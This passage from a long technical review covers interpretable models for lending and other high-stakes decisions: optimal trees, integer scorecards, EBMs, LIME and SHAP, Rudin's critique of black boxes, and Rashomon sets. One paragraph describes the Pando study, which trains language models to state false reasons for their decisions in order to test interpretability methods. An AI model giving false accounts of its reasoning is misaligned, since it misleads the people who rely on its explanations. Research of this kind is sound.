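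"Best" here means best for the training records, the chosen λ and the questions allowed. An income feature with 5,000 different values has 4,999 possible cut-offs, and some earlier programs saved time by ignoring those between neighbouring records with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues built a data set on which this shortcut lowers the best achievable accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. GOSDT easily handles tens of thousands of records but works best with a small or medium number of features.

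*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up the search for optimal decision trees by using guesses from a boosted-tree model. On COMPAS records and credit data from FICO, the US credit-scoring company, the method generally reached a given accuracy sooner than a commercial program for optimal trees. But Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce small models take significantly longer to train.

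### A scorecard, worked through

Suppose a lender predicts default with three questions. Unlike in scorecard E, points here count against the applicant.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Recent late payment | 2 |
| Credit use above 80% of the limit | 2 |
| Account under two years old | 1 |
| Constant, added for everyone | −4 |

The lender converts the total into a probability:

risk of default = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

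An applicant with a recent late payment and a new account scores 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, so her risk is 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. Without the late payment she would score −3, a risk of about 5%. With only six possible totals, the lender can print the whole conversion on the card:

| Score | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 20%, it refuses her, and the card shows why. Her late payment added two points and her new account added one. Her credit use added nothing, so the lender can't truthfully cite it as a reason. She would have passed without the late payment. She would also have passed with an older account, which would have given her a score of −2 and a risk of 12%.

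The model adds up an applicant's points, and each point multiplies the odds of default by e, about 2.7. The same points can therefore change the risk by different amounts for different applicants. The late payment raises this applicant's risk by 22 percentage points, but it would raise the risk of someone with no other points by only 10, from 2% to 12%.

### Finding the best whole-number points

Such scorecards date back at least to the 1920s, when Ernest Burgess scored prisoners on their chances of succeeding on parole. Experts have usually chosen the points themselves or rounded the weights of a logistic regression. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) show in *FasterRisk* why rounding works badly. Weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the first feature counts no more than the next two, and the last three are dropped from the model.

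Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, searches for whole-number points directly. It solves

minimise (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × number of features used

where sᵢ is borrower i's score, yᵢ is 1 for a default and −1 for a repaid loan, and the points must be whole numbers in a small range such as −5 to 5. The first term, the logistic loss, punishes confident mistakes most. A borrower who defaults after a prediction of 27% adds 1.3 to the sum, while one who defaults after a prediction of 5% adds 3.0. C₀ plays the part of λ.

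With 20 possible features and 11 possible values for each, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ combinations. RiskSLIM narrows them down using the shape of the logistic loss, which curves upwards like a bowl. A flat plane that touches the bowl at one point never rises above it elsewhere. The algorithm uses a collection of these planes to approximate the loss. Minimising the approximation is much faster than minimising the loss itself, and gives a lower bound on the lowest possible loss. Whenever this produces a card with whole-number points, the algorithm calculates the card's true loss and adds a plane that touches the bowl there, which improves the approximation.

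The algorithm first allows fractional points. If the best answer gives late payments 2.4 points, the algorithm divides the possible cards into those that give late payments at most 2 points and those that give at least 3. It drops a group if that group's lower bound is no better than the best whole-number card found so far, as GOSDT does with trees. In a test on 50,000 artificial records with 20 features, it found a card within 10% of the best value in 9 minutes and the best card in just under four hours. An older cutting-plane method, which had to solve a whole-number problem in every round, stalled at round 86 and still had a poor card after six hours.

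The lender can add its own conditions to the search. Ustun and Rudin list several, such as using 5 to 10 features, allowing at most three age thresholds, or limiting disparate impact between groups. The lender can also restrict the points for late payments to 0 or more, so that late payments never lower the predicted risk. If RiskSLIM proves that even the best card meeting these conditions performs poorly on the training data, the lender knows the conditions are too strict and more searching won't help.

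FasterRisk is faster but does not provide this proof. It first builds a model with fractional weights by adding one feature at a time, keeping the ten most promising candidates at each stage. It then swaps single features to collect alternatives of similar quality. Finally, it multiplies each model's weights by various constants before rounding. Multiplied by 3, the six weights above become 4.35, 2.61, 2.49, 1.41, 0.69 and 0.45, which round to 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0. These points preserve the differences between the weights much better, and the lender only has to divide the total by 3 before converting it to a risk. This example simplifies the rounding, since FasterRisk rounds one weight at a time and takes account of the errors made so far.

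FasterRisk, Liu and colleagues' method, finished within minutes, while RiskSLIM exceeded a 15-minute limit for cards with more than two features on the COMPAS data and more than one on the FICO data. FasterRisk's cards also predicted better. This is consistent with the claim that RiskSLIM finds the best card, because FasterRisk's multiplier allows many cards that RiskSLIM does not search.

### Additive models and their curves

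A scorecard gives everyone with credit use above 80% the same two points, whether the figure is 81% or 100%. Additive models, such as C and D in the five-model table, replace the points with curves:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here p is the risk of default, β₀ is a constant and each f is the curve for one feature. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) explains how an explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves.

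The algorithm first divides each feature into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of records. It then fits a very small tree using only the first feature, say income, multiplies the tree's predictions by a low learning rate, such as 0.01, and adds them to the income curve. Next it calculates the residuals, the differences between the actual outcomes and the current predictions, and fits a small tree to them using only the second feature. After the last feature, it returns to income and repeats the cycle.

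If borrowers in one income range default 5 percentage points more often than the model predicts, one step raises the curve there by only about 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, recommend 5,000 rounds for the best results. They use small steps so that the order of the features does not matter, since a large first step could attribute to income a pattern that belongs partly to debt. When training ends, the thousands of income trees add up to one value per bin. The lender can plot these values as a curve, and the model only has to look up the value for a borrower's income.

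Separate curves can't represent patterns that depend on two features together. For example, high credit use might be a much worse sign on a new account than on an old one. EBMs therefore add a few terms for pairs of features, written fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a reader can view as a heat map. To find useful pairs, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, fit the single curves first and then look for patterns in the residuals, the errors that remain. For each pair, their method cuts each feature at one value, dividing borrowers into four groups, and predicts the average residual in each group. It tries all possible cuts and ranks the pairs by how much of the remaining error the best cuts remove.

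The developer then adds the top few pairs. In the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs, a number they chose by cross-validation. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) notes that each pair needs a lot of data because its bins combine those of both features. Pairing two features that have 32 bins each produces 1,024 cells, many of which may hold few borrowers.

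To explain a refusal, the lender lists the applicant's terms by size. Late payments might have added 0.9 to her score and credit use 0.4, while her income subtracted 0.3. If the combination of credit use and account age added another 0.3, the lender has to name both features, because that amount depends on both.

A curve fitted to limited data may also wobble. Suppose one, two and three late payments add 0.8, 0.7 and 1.2 to the risk score. A refused applicant with one late payment could fairly ask why a second would have helped her. The lender can stop the curve from falling by replacing the first two values with their average, weighted by the number of borrowers in each group. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a talk on the pneumonia model, Caruana (2022) treated the age curve's behaviour above 100 as a problem to fix in this way.

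### Recent designs

Developers can combine these forms with a fairness penalty. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, trained an EBM to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and chose its settings by minimising (1 − AUC) + λ × the gap between the sexes in positive predictions. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, while AUC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928. The lower ranking of sex does not prove that the gap closed, because other features can be proxies for sex.

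Other models learn the curves with neural networks instead of trees. Billa and colleagues included one such model, IGANN, in their 2026 benchmark alongside the EBM.

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, try to make a less restricted neural network readable. They first train an ordinary network on the tabular data. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then translates the first network's internal values into new features, only some of which are active for any one person. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. To interpret a feature, the researchers find the training records that activate it most strongly and learn a short rule describing them, such as "not married, aged 37 or under, with less than a certain level of education".

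The researchers call the model fully interpretable, but their own figures make this doubtful. On a data set of 1,000 loans, an average decision involved 19 active features, and each rule had about three conditions, so a loan officer would have to check more than 50 conditions. The rules are also incomplete. The one just quoted covers 61% of the records that strongly activate its feature, and another covers only 24%. Some features have no rule but still affect predictions. The rules are post hoc explanations of the features, although the weighted sum of those features is exact.

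### What a simple form can hide

When features are correlated, a model can leave out one that matters. FasterRisk produced two five-item scorecards for judging whether a breast lesion is malignant, with test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. One subtracts two points for an oval shape, while the other leaves out oval shape and adds a point for patients aged 45 or over. A doctor who saw only the second card might conclude that an oval shape is irrelevant.

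Additive models tend to split an effect between correlated features, which can make a list of reasons misleading. Suppose two similar measures of debt each add 0.4 to an applicant's score and a late payment adds 0.6. The late payment heads her list of reasons, although debt contributed 0.8 in total. Lou and colleagues also warn that correlation can make their method select pairs of features that don't actually interact. A lender can reduce these problems by grouping similar features or allowing only one from each group.

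Readers may also see cause and effect in a curve when the data do not support it, as with asthma in the pneumonia model. The same model predicted a lower risk for patients without a recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function. Doctors had probably not ordered the test for patients who looked healthy, so the lower risk does not mean that skipping it protects patients. The records stored the missing result as zero. Heart rate was also missing and stored as zero for 91% of patients, and no recorded value lay between 40 and 120, so the model had no data for the normal range of its heart rate curve.

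Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers almost always reflect human behaviour or policy. He considers the unedited pneumonia model suitable for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. Lenders should read a scorecard with similar care. The card shows exactly how the late payment changed the applicant's score and the lender's decision. It does not show that paying on time would have cut her actual chance of default from 27% to 5%, because people who pay late may differ from others in ways the card does not record.

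A short model is also of little use if people cannot understand its features. A scorecard might award three points for "external risk index above 62", where the index comes from another company's black box. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a loan refused because the applicant's "character" was too low. They asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two data sets, one on telephone customers and one on smokers. They then kept the five features that people understood best from the ten most predictive. They report that accuracy remained high, but they judged the resulting explanations themselves and have not yet tested them on users.

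Their participants were also not the people who would receive such explanations, which matters because, as Rossberg and colleagues point out, a patient and a doctor need different ones. Caruana and colleagues found that some users are more comfortable with graphs than with numbers, so they drew a graph even for a yes-or-no feature such as asthma. Experts may also need explanations to fit what they know about the subject. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) reports that an EBM can be accurate and transparent and still give explanations that an expert's knowledge does not justify.

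## Readable models compared with black boxes explained afterwards

A lender can also choose a model that nobody can read, then explain its predictions. In the five-model table, boosted-tree model B and additive model D both met the floor of 0.80 on the approval-rate ratio, but B was right about 7 more applicants in every 1,000. The lender can take the reasons for a refusal from D's own curves, but for B it needs a post hoc explanation. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods for producing one, can give different answers for the same applicant.

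### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs no access to the inside of a model. It creates many altered copies of the applicant's record, obtains the black box's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple model to those predictions, usually a weighted sum. It solves

minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

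where z is an altered copy, f is the black box and g is the simple model. The weight π(z) = exp(−distance²/σ²) is largest for copies close to the original record, so g only has to imitate the black box for similar applicants. Ω(g) keeps g short, for example by limiting the number of features.

Suppose a black box predicts the risk of default from two yes-or-no features:

| | Low credit use | High credit use |
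|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 4% | 8% |
| Late payment | 12% | 40% |

An applicant has a late payment and high credit use, so her predicted risk is 40%. The lender refuses anyone above 20%.

LIME can alter her record by removing either feature or both. Suppose it gives a weight of 1 to the original record, 0.5 to each copy missing one feature and 0.25 to the copy missing both. In the best-fitting sum, the late payment then adds 24 percentage points to her risk and high credit use adds 20, and her total risk is 37% instead of the model's 40%. If all four records count equally, the two features add 20 and 16 points. The weights depend on σ, which the user sets, so two lenders with the same model could give this applicant different figures.

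Explanations like this can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and correctly classified 94% of the test posts. They could not read the model itself, but they used LIME to find that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test data had the same flaw, as with asthma in the pneumonia data.

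### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

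M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. In effect, the method reveals the applicant's features one at a time, credits each with the change in the average prediction, and repeats this for every possible order. The factorial factor is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

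Two features have only two orders, each with a weight of ½. Suppose half of all borrowers have a late payment, half have high credit use, and the two are unrelated. The average prediction is then 16%. It rises to 26% if only the late payment is known, and to 24% if only the high credit use is known. The SHAP values are

late payment: ½ × (26 − 16) + ½ × (40 − 24) = 13

high credit use: ½ × (24 − 16) + ½ × (40 − 26) = 11

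These amounts and the average of 16% add up to exactly 40%, the model's prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature receives zero. Their third requirement is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the amount assigned to it doesn't fall. They prove that among explanations that add up one amount per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties.

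The applicant could easily misread these values. If she subtracts 13 from 40, she will conclude that without the late payment her risk would have been 27% and the lender would still have refused her. The table shows that her risk would have been 8%. The drop is 32 points rather than 13 because the two features raise the risk mainly in combination, and SHAP divides the effect of the combination between them. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's Court of Justice suggested telling people how much the result would have changed with different data, which a SHAP value does not measure.

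An explanation can also give weight to a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one it uses. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk for borrowers with a late payment and 10% for everyone else, and ignores credit use. Half of all borrowers have a late payment, but 80% of those with high credit use do. The average prediction is therefore 25% for all borrowers and 34% for those with high credit use. For an applicant with both a late payment and high credit use, the formula attributes 10.5 percentage points to the late payment and 4.5 to credit use, even though the model doesn't use it. A US lender that listed credit use among its reasons for denying credit would break the rule that it may name only factors it scored.

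A program can avoid this by treating the features as unrelated, a simplification that Lundberg and Lee use for some of their estimates. Credit use then receives zero in this example. But the program must run the model on combinations of features that rarely occur in real borrowers, where the model's predictions may be unreliable.

An exact calculation is also slow, because 20 features form more than a million sets. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values with a weighted regression much like LIME's, using weights they derive from the Shapley formula. A linear model with unrelated features needs no estimate, because each value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average.

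### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. The paper appeared in a journal in 2019 and became a standard reference for this position.

Its central argument is that a simpler explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful to it. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, the lender could use the explanation as its model and discard the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell whether she is one of them.

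This first point applies less to SHAP, whose values always add up to the actual prediction. But Rudin also notes that an explanation can match every prediction and still use different features from the model. In Rudin's example, ProPublica's journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The lender that blamed the applicant's credit use may likewise have named a feature its model did not use.

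Some objections to black boxes are practical. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. A judge who could read the model would see this and know to consider the seriousness separately.

Rudin compares COMPAS with a model made of three rules. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County, the two models have similar false positive and false negative rates. This is good evidence that courts gain little accuracy from COMPAS, although a court might object to a rule that uses sex.

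Rudin proposes two legal rules. The stronger would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Even under the weaker rule, a lender would have to build a model like D before choosing B, and many lenders might otherwise never try to build one.

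### Reasons to keep the black box

One reason for using black boxes is commercial, since a company that sells predictions has little to sell once customers can copy its model from a card. Rudin accepts this and concedes that mandating readable models too broadly could discourage companies from building useful systems. But the commercial argument is more a reason to keep a model secret than to make it complex. According to Rudin, COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. A lender could likewise keep a scorecard from the public but show it to regulators and tell each applicant her own points.

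Companies also say that secrecy prevents people from gaming a model. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward only real improvement, so that anyone who raises her score also becomes a safer borrower. Few lenders could build an accurate score using only features that meet this standard. For example, a borrower can lower her measured debt ratio by raising her credit limit, without paying off any debt.

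Ribeiro and colleagues also favor post hoc methods because different people need different explanations. A machine learning specialist may be able to read a small network of probabilities, while a layperson may prefer a few weighted features. With a post hoc method, the lender can produce both without changing the model. It can also compare models of different types in the same format, and keep the same explanation system when it replaces the model. Readable models allow some of this too. The lender can give the loan officer the full curves of model D and the applicant only the two largest contributions, and both explanations would be exact.

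Explanations may also reveal a fault without showing how to repair it. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that rates someone as high-risk because their credit score is high. The explanation makes the mistake obvious, but existing methods give the developer no way to correct it. With an additive model, the developer could redraw the curve for credit scores.

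The remaining reason to use a black box is accuracy. If black boxes predict much better, a lender that insists on a readable model will refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more people who default.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables whose features have clear meanings. Rudin draws on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Because the researchers could understand their results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose. After they corrected these, their most accurate models were short and readable.

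A much larger recent study supports the same conclusion. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) trained ten types of model on data from 442,067 respondents to a US health survey to identify people who had ever had a heart attack. The additive model, an EBM, reached an AUC of 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, and 0.8440 for the best of the ten. The researchers had decided beforehand that a shortfall of less than 0.005 would not matter, and the EBM never trailed another model by that much.

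The choice of features affected AUC far more than the choice between CatBoost and the EBM. Earlier studies had included a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which may both result from the heart attack that the model is supposed to detect. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than fifty times the difference between CatBoost and the EBM. Even logistic regression reached 0.8405 without them. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the most accurate model needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

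The result may not hold for every table. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a larger gap on eight smaller classification data sets, none of which concerned loans. Their black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model. This means the black boxes ranked about 17 more pairs correctly out of every 1,000, where each pair has one positive and one negative case. The additive model had no terms for pairs of features, which an EBM can include, so a better readable model might close part of the gap.

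Elhadri and colleagues, whose neural network XNNTAB builds its own features, report results that range from near equality to a very large gap. They use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, and average it over the possible outcomes.

| Data set | Boosted trees | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
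| Phases of a gesture | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| Type of forest cover | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |

Logistic regression performs nearly as well as boosted trees on the loans, but much worse on gestures and forest cover, probably because those outcomes depend on complicated combinations of measurements. XNNTAB closes much of the gap, but an average decision about forest cover involves 115 of its features, too many for anyone to check the prediction by reading it. For these tasks, there is a real trade-off between performance and readability, at least among the models compared.

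Billa and colleagues compared readable methods only with each other, so their benchmark shows how much accuracy a poor choice of readable model can lose, but not how readable models compare with black boxes. They tested nine methods for predicting quantities, such as prices, on 137 data sets and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on 79, with four methods in both groups. For quantities, EBMs did best, and a method that searches for short formulas came close. Linear models fell behind, especially where relationships were curved. EBMs and decision trees did worse as the number of features grew.

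For yes-or-no outcomes such as repayment, EBMs had only a slight advantage. The results of most other methods overlapped too much for the researchers to rank them, and the researchers could not predict from a data set's properties which method would do best. A lender therefore has to try several methods. A lender that tries only a decision tree and finds it inaccurate has learned little about readable models in general.

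Billa and colleagues also found that GOSDT, which searches for optimal small trees, took about 100 times as long to train as ordinary tree programs. Its trees were much smaller and predicted almost as well. IGANN, the additive neural network, took even longer. But they limited each final training run to 300 seconds, a negligible delay for a lender that updates its model a few times a year. Specialists' time is probably a larger expense. Rudin acknowledges that readable models take more expertise to build and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build them.

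The best-known test on credit data began at the 2017 symposium in Long Beach, where the organisers launched an Explainability in Machine Learning Challenge. FICO supplied records of people who had applied for credit secured on their homes, and entrants were to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University submitted a readable model instead. Rudin and Joanna Radin later wrote about the contest in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). The contest is a useful precedent for lenders, but it covers one data set from one company.

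### Whether explanations match the model

Explanation methods often differ on which features drive a prediction. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem, and Selbæk and Hammer cite it as a reason for their test. They argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it.

Selbæk and Hammer computed SHAP values for many records, averaged them at each value of a feature to get a curve, and added the curves together to rebuild a predictor. They did the same with LIME. The SHAP predictor had an AUC of 0.895, close to the additive model's 0.900, while the LIME predictor had an AUC of 0.845. They conclude that an accurate black box with explanations performs well, since the user keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what a readable model would have shown.

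Their other results make this less reassuring for an applicant. The SHAP curves accounted for about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, and the LIME curves for about 54%. Rescaling LIME's curves raised its figure to 76%, so part of its error was in the size of the effects. A black box would give the lender more accuracy than the additive model because it uses combinations of features, which these curves cannot show. A SHAP explanation of a single prediction does include each feature's share of such combinations, but the applicant cannot see that a combination was involved, as with the 13 points for the late payment.

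In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) checked explanations directly against the models' behaviour. They trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and another 85 to predict wine quality. They kept those whose error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. For each prediction, they changed one feature at a time and compared the effects with the SHAP and LIME values.

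Changing the feature to which SHAP or LIME assigns the highest value should move the prediction more than changing the one with the lowest. This did not hold for 6% of the house predictions with either method. On the wine data, where the features are correlated, it did not hold for 26% with SHAP and 20% with LIME. Features with values near zero should hardly matter, but 26% to 33% of them noticeably changed the prediction or the explanation. The ratio between the two highest values was even less reliable, failing to match the ratio between the features' effects in 33% to 70% of cases.

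That last failure arises partly because a SHAP value is defined as an average over many situations and is not meant to predict the effect of a single change. Both methods also ranked the features by their effects far better than random values would. But a lender that must put the principal reasons in order needs a more accurate ranking than that. A 20% error rate on the simplest comparison would be hard to defend in refusal notices. The tests covered only two data sets, neither about credit, so the rate for a lender's model could be higher or lower.

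Spieker and colleagues also used the near-equal models to examine disagreements between models. SHAP gave two models different top features in 10% to 12% of comparisons, but in at least two-thirds of those cases, the models did not differ in the way the explanations implied. LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly every model. The models may have agreed, or LIME may have failed to show their differences. A lender comparing A and B by their SHAP values should therefore test any difference on the models themselves before it influences the choice.

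Choosing an explanation by a standard quality score can lead to picking a worse one. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, by adding noise or shuffling their curves, and checked whether the originals scored better on six quality measures. On three of them, including the researchers' own, the originals scored better at least 95% of the time. On two measures that reward an explanation for concentrating on few features, the damaged version scored better about two-thirds of the time. A short list of reasons may suit an applicant, but its length is not evidence that the reasons are correct.

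### What people do with explanations

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people can act on it. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants saw models that predicted New York apartment prices. The models behaved identically but differed in how many features they used and whether they displayed their weights. People who saw a model with few features and visible weights were better at predicting its output. They did not follow its predictions more closely, though, and people who saw the weights were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

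*It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), by Andrew Bell and colleagues, compared readable models with explained black boxes in two public policy settings. Its result was similarly awkward, because people understood the readable models no better than the black boxes. These findings weaken the assumption that a professional will catch errors because the model is readable. They matter less for the pneumonia case, where specialists studied the whole model before anyone used it. They also don't show whether the explanations of black boxes are faithful, because people can understand a false explanation.

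The form of an explanation matters, but researchers disagree about which form is best. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) notes that some earlier experiments favoured rules and others favoured weights. In the study, 340 people were given rules, weights or a mixture of the two to explain models that judged wine and mushrooms. Over 27,600 trials, people were better at predicting a model's output than at working out how a change to the input would alter it. A refused loan applicant who wants to know what to improve faces this second, harder task, but the lender could instead tell her directly what change would alter the decision.

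Explanations help most when they contain something people do not already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people judged texts with the help of a model. All three types of explanation improved decisions about whether a text was deceptive. They hardly helped people decide whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what readers could see for themselves. This suggests that a lender could start cheaply by having loan officers decide some cases without explanations and finding out where they go wrong.

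The effect of explanations also depends on how accurate people think the model is. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), a study of models that forecast the outcomes of business processes, explanations improved performance more among people who thought the model was less accurate. Those people also agreed with the model more after seeing what would have changed its prediction, and their average agreement rose from 3.16 to 3.48. Greater agreement is an improvement only when the model is right, because a loan officer who trusts a wrong prediction because it came with a reason is worse off than one who received no explanation.

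### Text, images and language models

Most of this evidence comes from tables, whose columns usually mean something to a person. A single pixel means nothing to a person on its own, so LIME divides a picture into patches and tests the effect of hiding them. It treats a text as a list of words that are present or absent. The presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain some patterns, and Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

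Rudin criticises saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a neural network. For one photograph of a dog, a network's map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as its map for "transverse flute". The maps showed which parts of the photograph influenced the network, but not why it would choose either label. Even so, knowing the location can sometimes reveal a fault. One network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" printed on the image, which identified the type of machine. Rudin accepts that a post hoc explanation would have exposed this too. Rudin also argues that developers can make image models partly readable without losing accuracy, but these models have no equivalent of a scorecard that a person can add up.

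Large language models raise a further problem because the reasons they give for their decisions may be false. In *Pando* (2026), researchers choose a rule and train language models to make yes-or-no decisions by it. Some models also learn to give the true rule as their reason, some learn to give a false one, and some give no reason. Because the researchers know the rule, they can check whether a method for examining a model's internals recovers it.

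The design also guards against overrating such methods. If a model's stated reasons are accurate, an investigator may learn everything necessary by asking for them, and a method that examines the internals will appear to succeed without having added anything. The method's value becomes clear only with models whose stated reasons are false or missing. A lender that let a language model decide on loans would also not know whether its stated reasons were accurate. The lender could not safely copy them into a notice of refusal without first testing whether changing the facts they mention changes the decision.

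## Choosing among models of nearly equal accuracy

In the five-model table, choosing model B over model A lowers accuracy by 0.005 and raises the approval-rate ratio from 0.71 to 0.83. A real lender can make such a choice only if it has several models that are about equally accurate but differ in fairness or readability. For many data sets, an enormous number of such models exist, but a training program normally returns only one.

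### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman observed in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that many models often reach similar accuracy by relying on different features (recounted in Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, 2021). He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting but coherent accounts of the same event.

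Researchers now call the collection of good models the Rashomon set. It consists of all models f for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Here L is a model's error, f* is the model of the chosen type with the lowest error, and ε is the margin the lender accepts. If all five models in the table are candidates, the lowest error is 0.140. With a margin of 0.01, the set contains A, B and C. Model D, the lender's choice when it required both fairness and readability, has an error of 0.152 and is included only if the margin is at least 0.012. The lender has to choose ε by deciding how much accuracy it can give up, because the mathematics does not determine it.

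The set also depends on whose records the lender uses to measure error. In *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) consider organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. They point out that a model can be within the margin on average but outside it for one of the organisations.

Models in the set can treat people very differently. Suppose two models each classify 850 of 1,000 people correctly and 150 incorrectly. They disagree on a person exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so they disagree on 300 people if they share no mistakes and on 100 people if they share 100 mistakes.

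The average disagreement across a whole set has a lower limit than this extreme case. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, prove that it is at most

2e(1 − e) + 2ε

where e is the lowest error plus the margin. With a lowest error of 0.15 and a margin of 0.01, the models can disagree about 29% of people on average. With a lowest error of 0.02, the limit is 8%. A lender whose best model is almost always right therefore has much less to choose from.

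### Listing, retraining and optimising

For small decision trees, a lender can list the entire set. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) show how in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, using TreeFARMS, an adaptation of GOSDT, which searches for the best small tree. TreeFARMS first finds the best score, adds the margin, and discards a partly built tree only if no way of completing it could bring its score within that margin.

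Suppose a tree's score is its error rate plus 0.01 per leaf, the lowest possible score is 0.160, and the lender accepts scores up to 5% higher, or 0.168. In a partial tree, the leaves that will not be split further already misclassify 125 of 1,000 loans. The finished tree would score at least 0.165 with four leaves and at least 0.175 with five. GOSDT would discard both the four-leaf and five-leaf trees because neither can beat 0.160. TreeFARMS would discard the five-leaf trees but keep searching the four-leaf trees, since some may score 0.168 or less.

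The list can be very long, so TreeFARMS stores it compactly. The error can take only about as many values as there are records, so huge numbers of trees and branches share the same score, and the program groups these instead of writing out every tree. On Monk2, a small test data set, it found about 100 million good trees in 46 seconds, while a method that samples trees at random found 488 distinct trees in the same time. On COMPAS data, a 15% margin and a small penalty per leaf produced about 10¹² trees, too many to hold in memory, though the program can draw a random sample from them.

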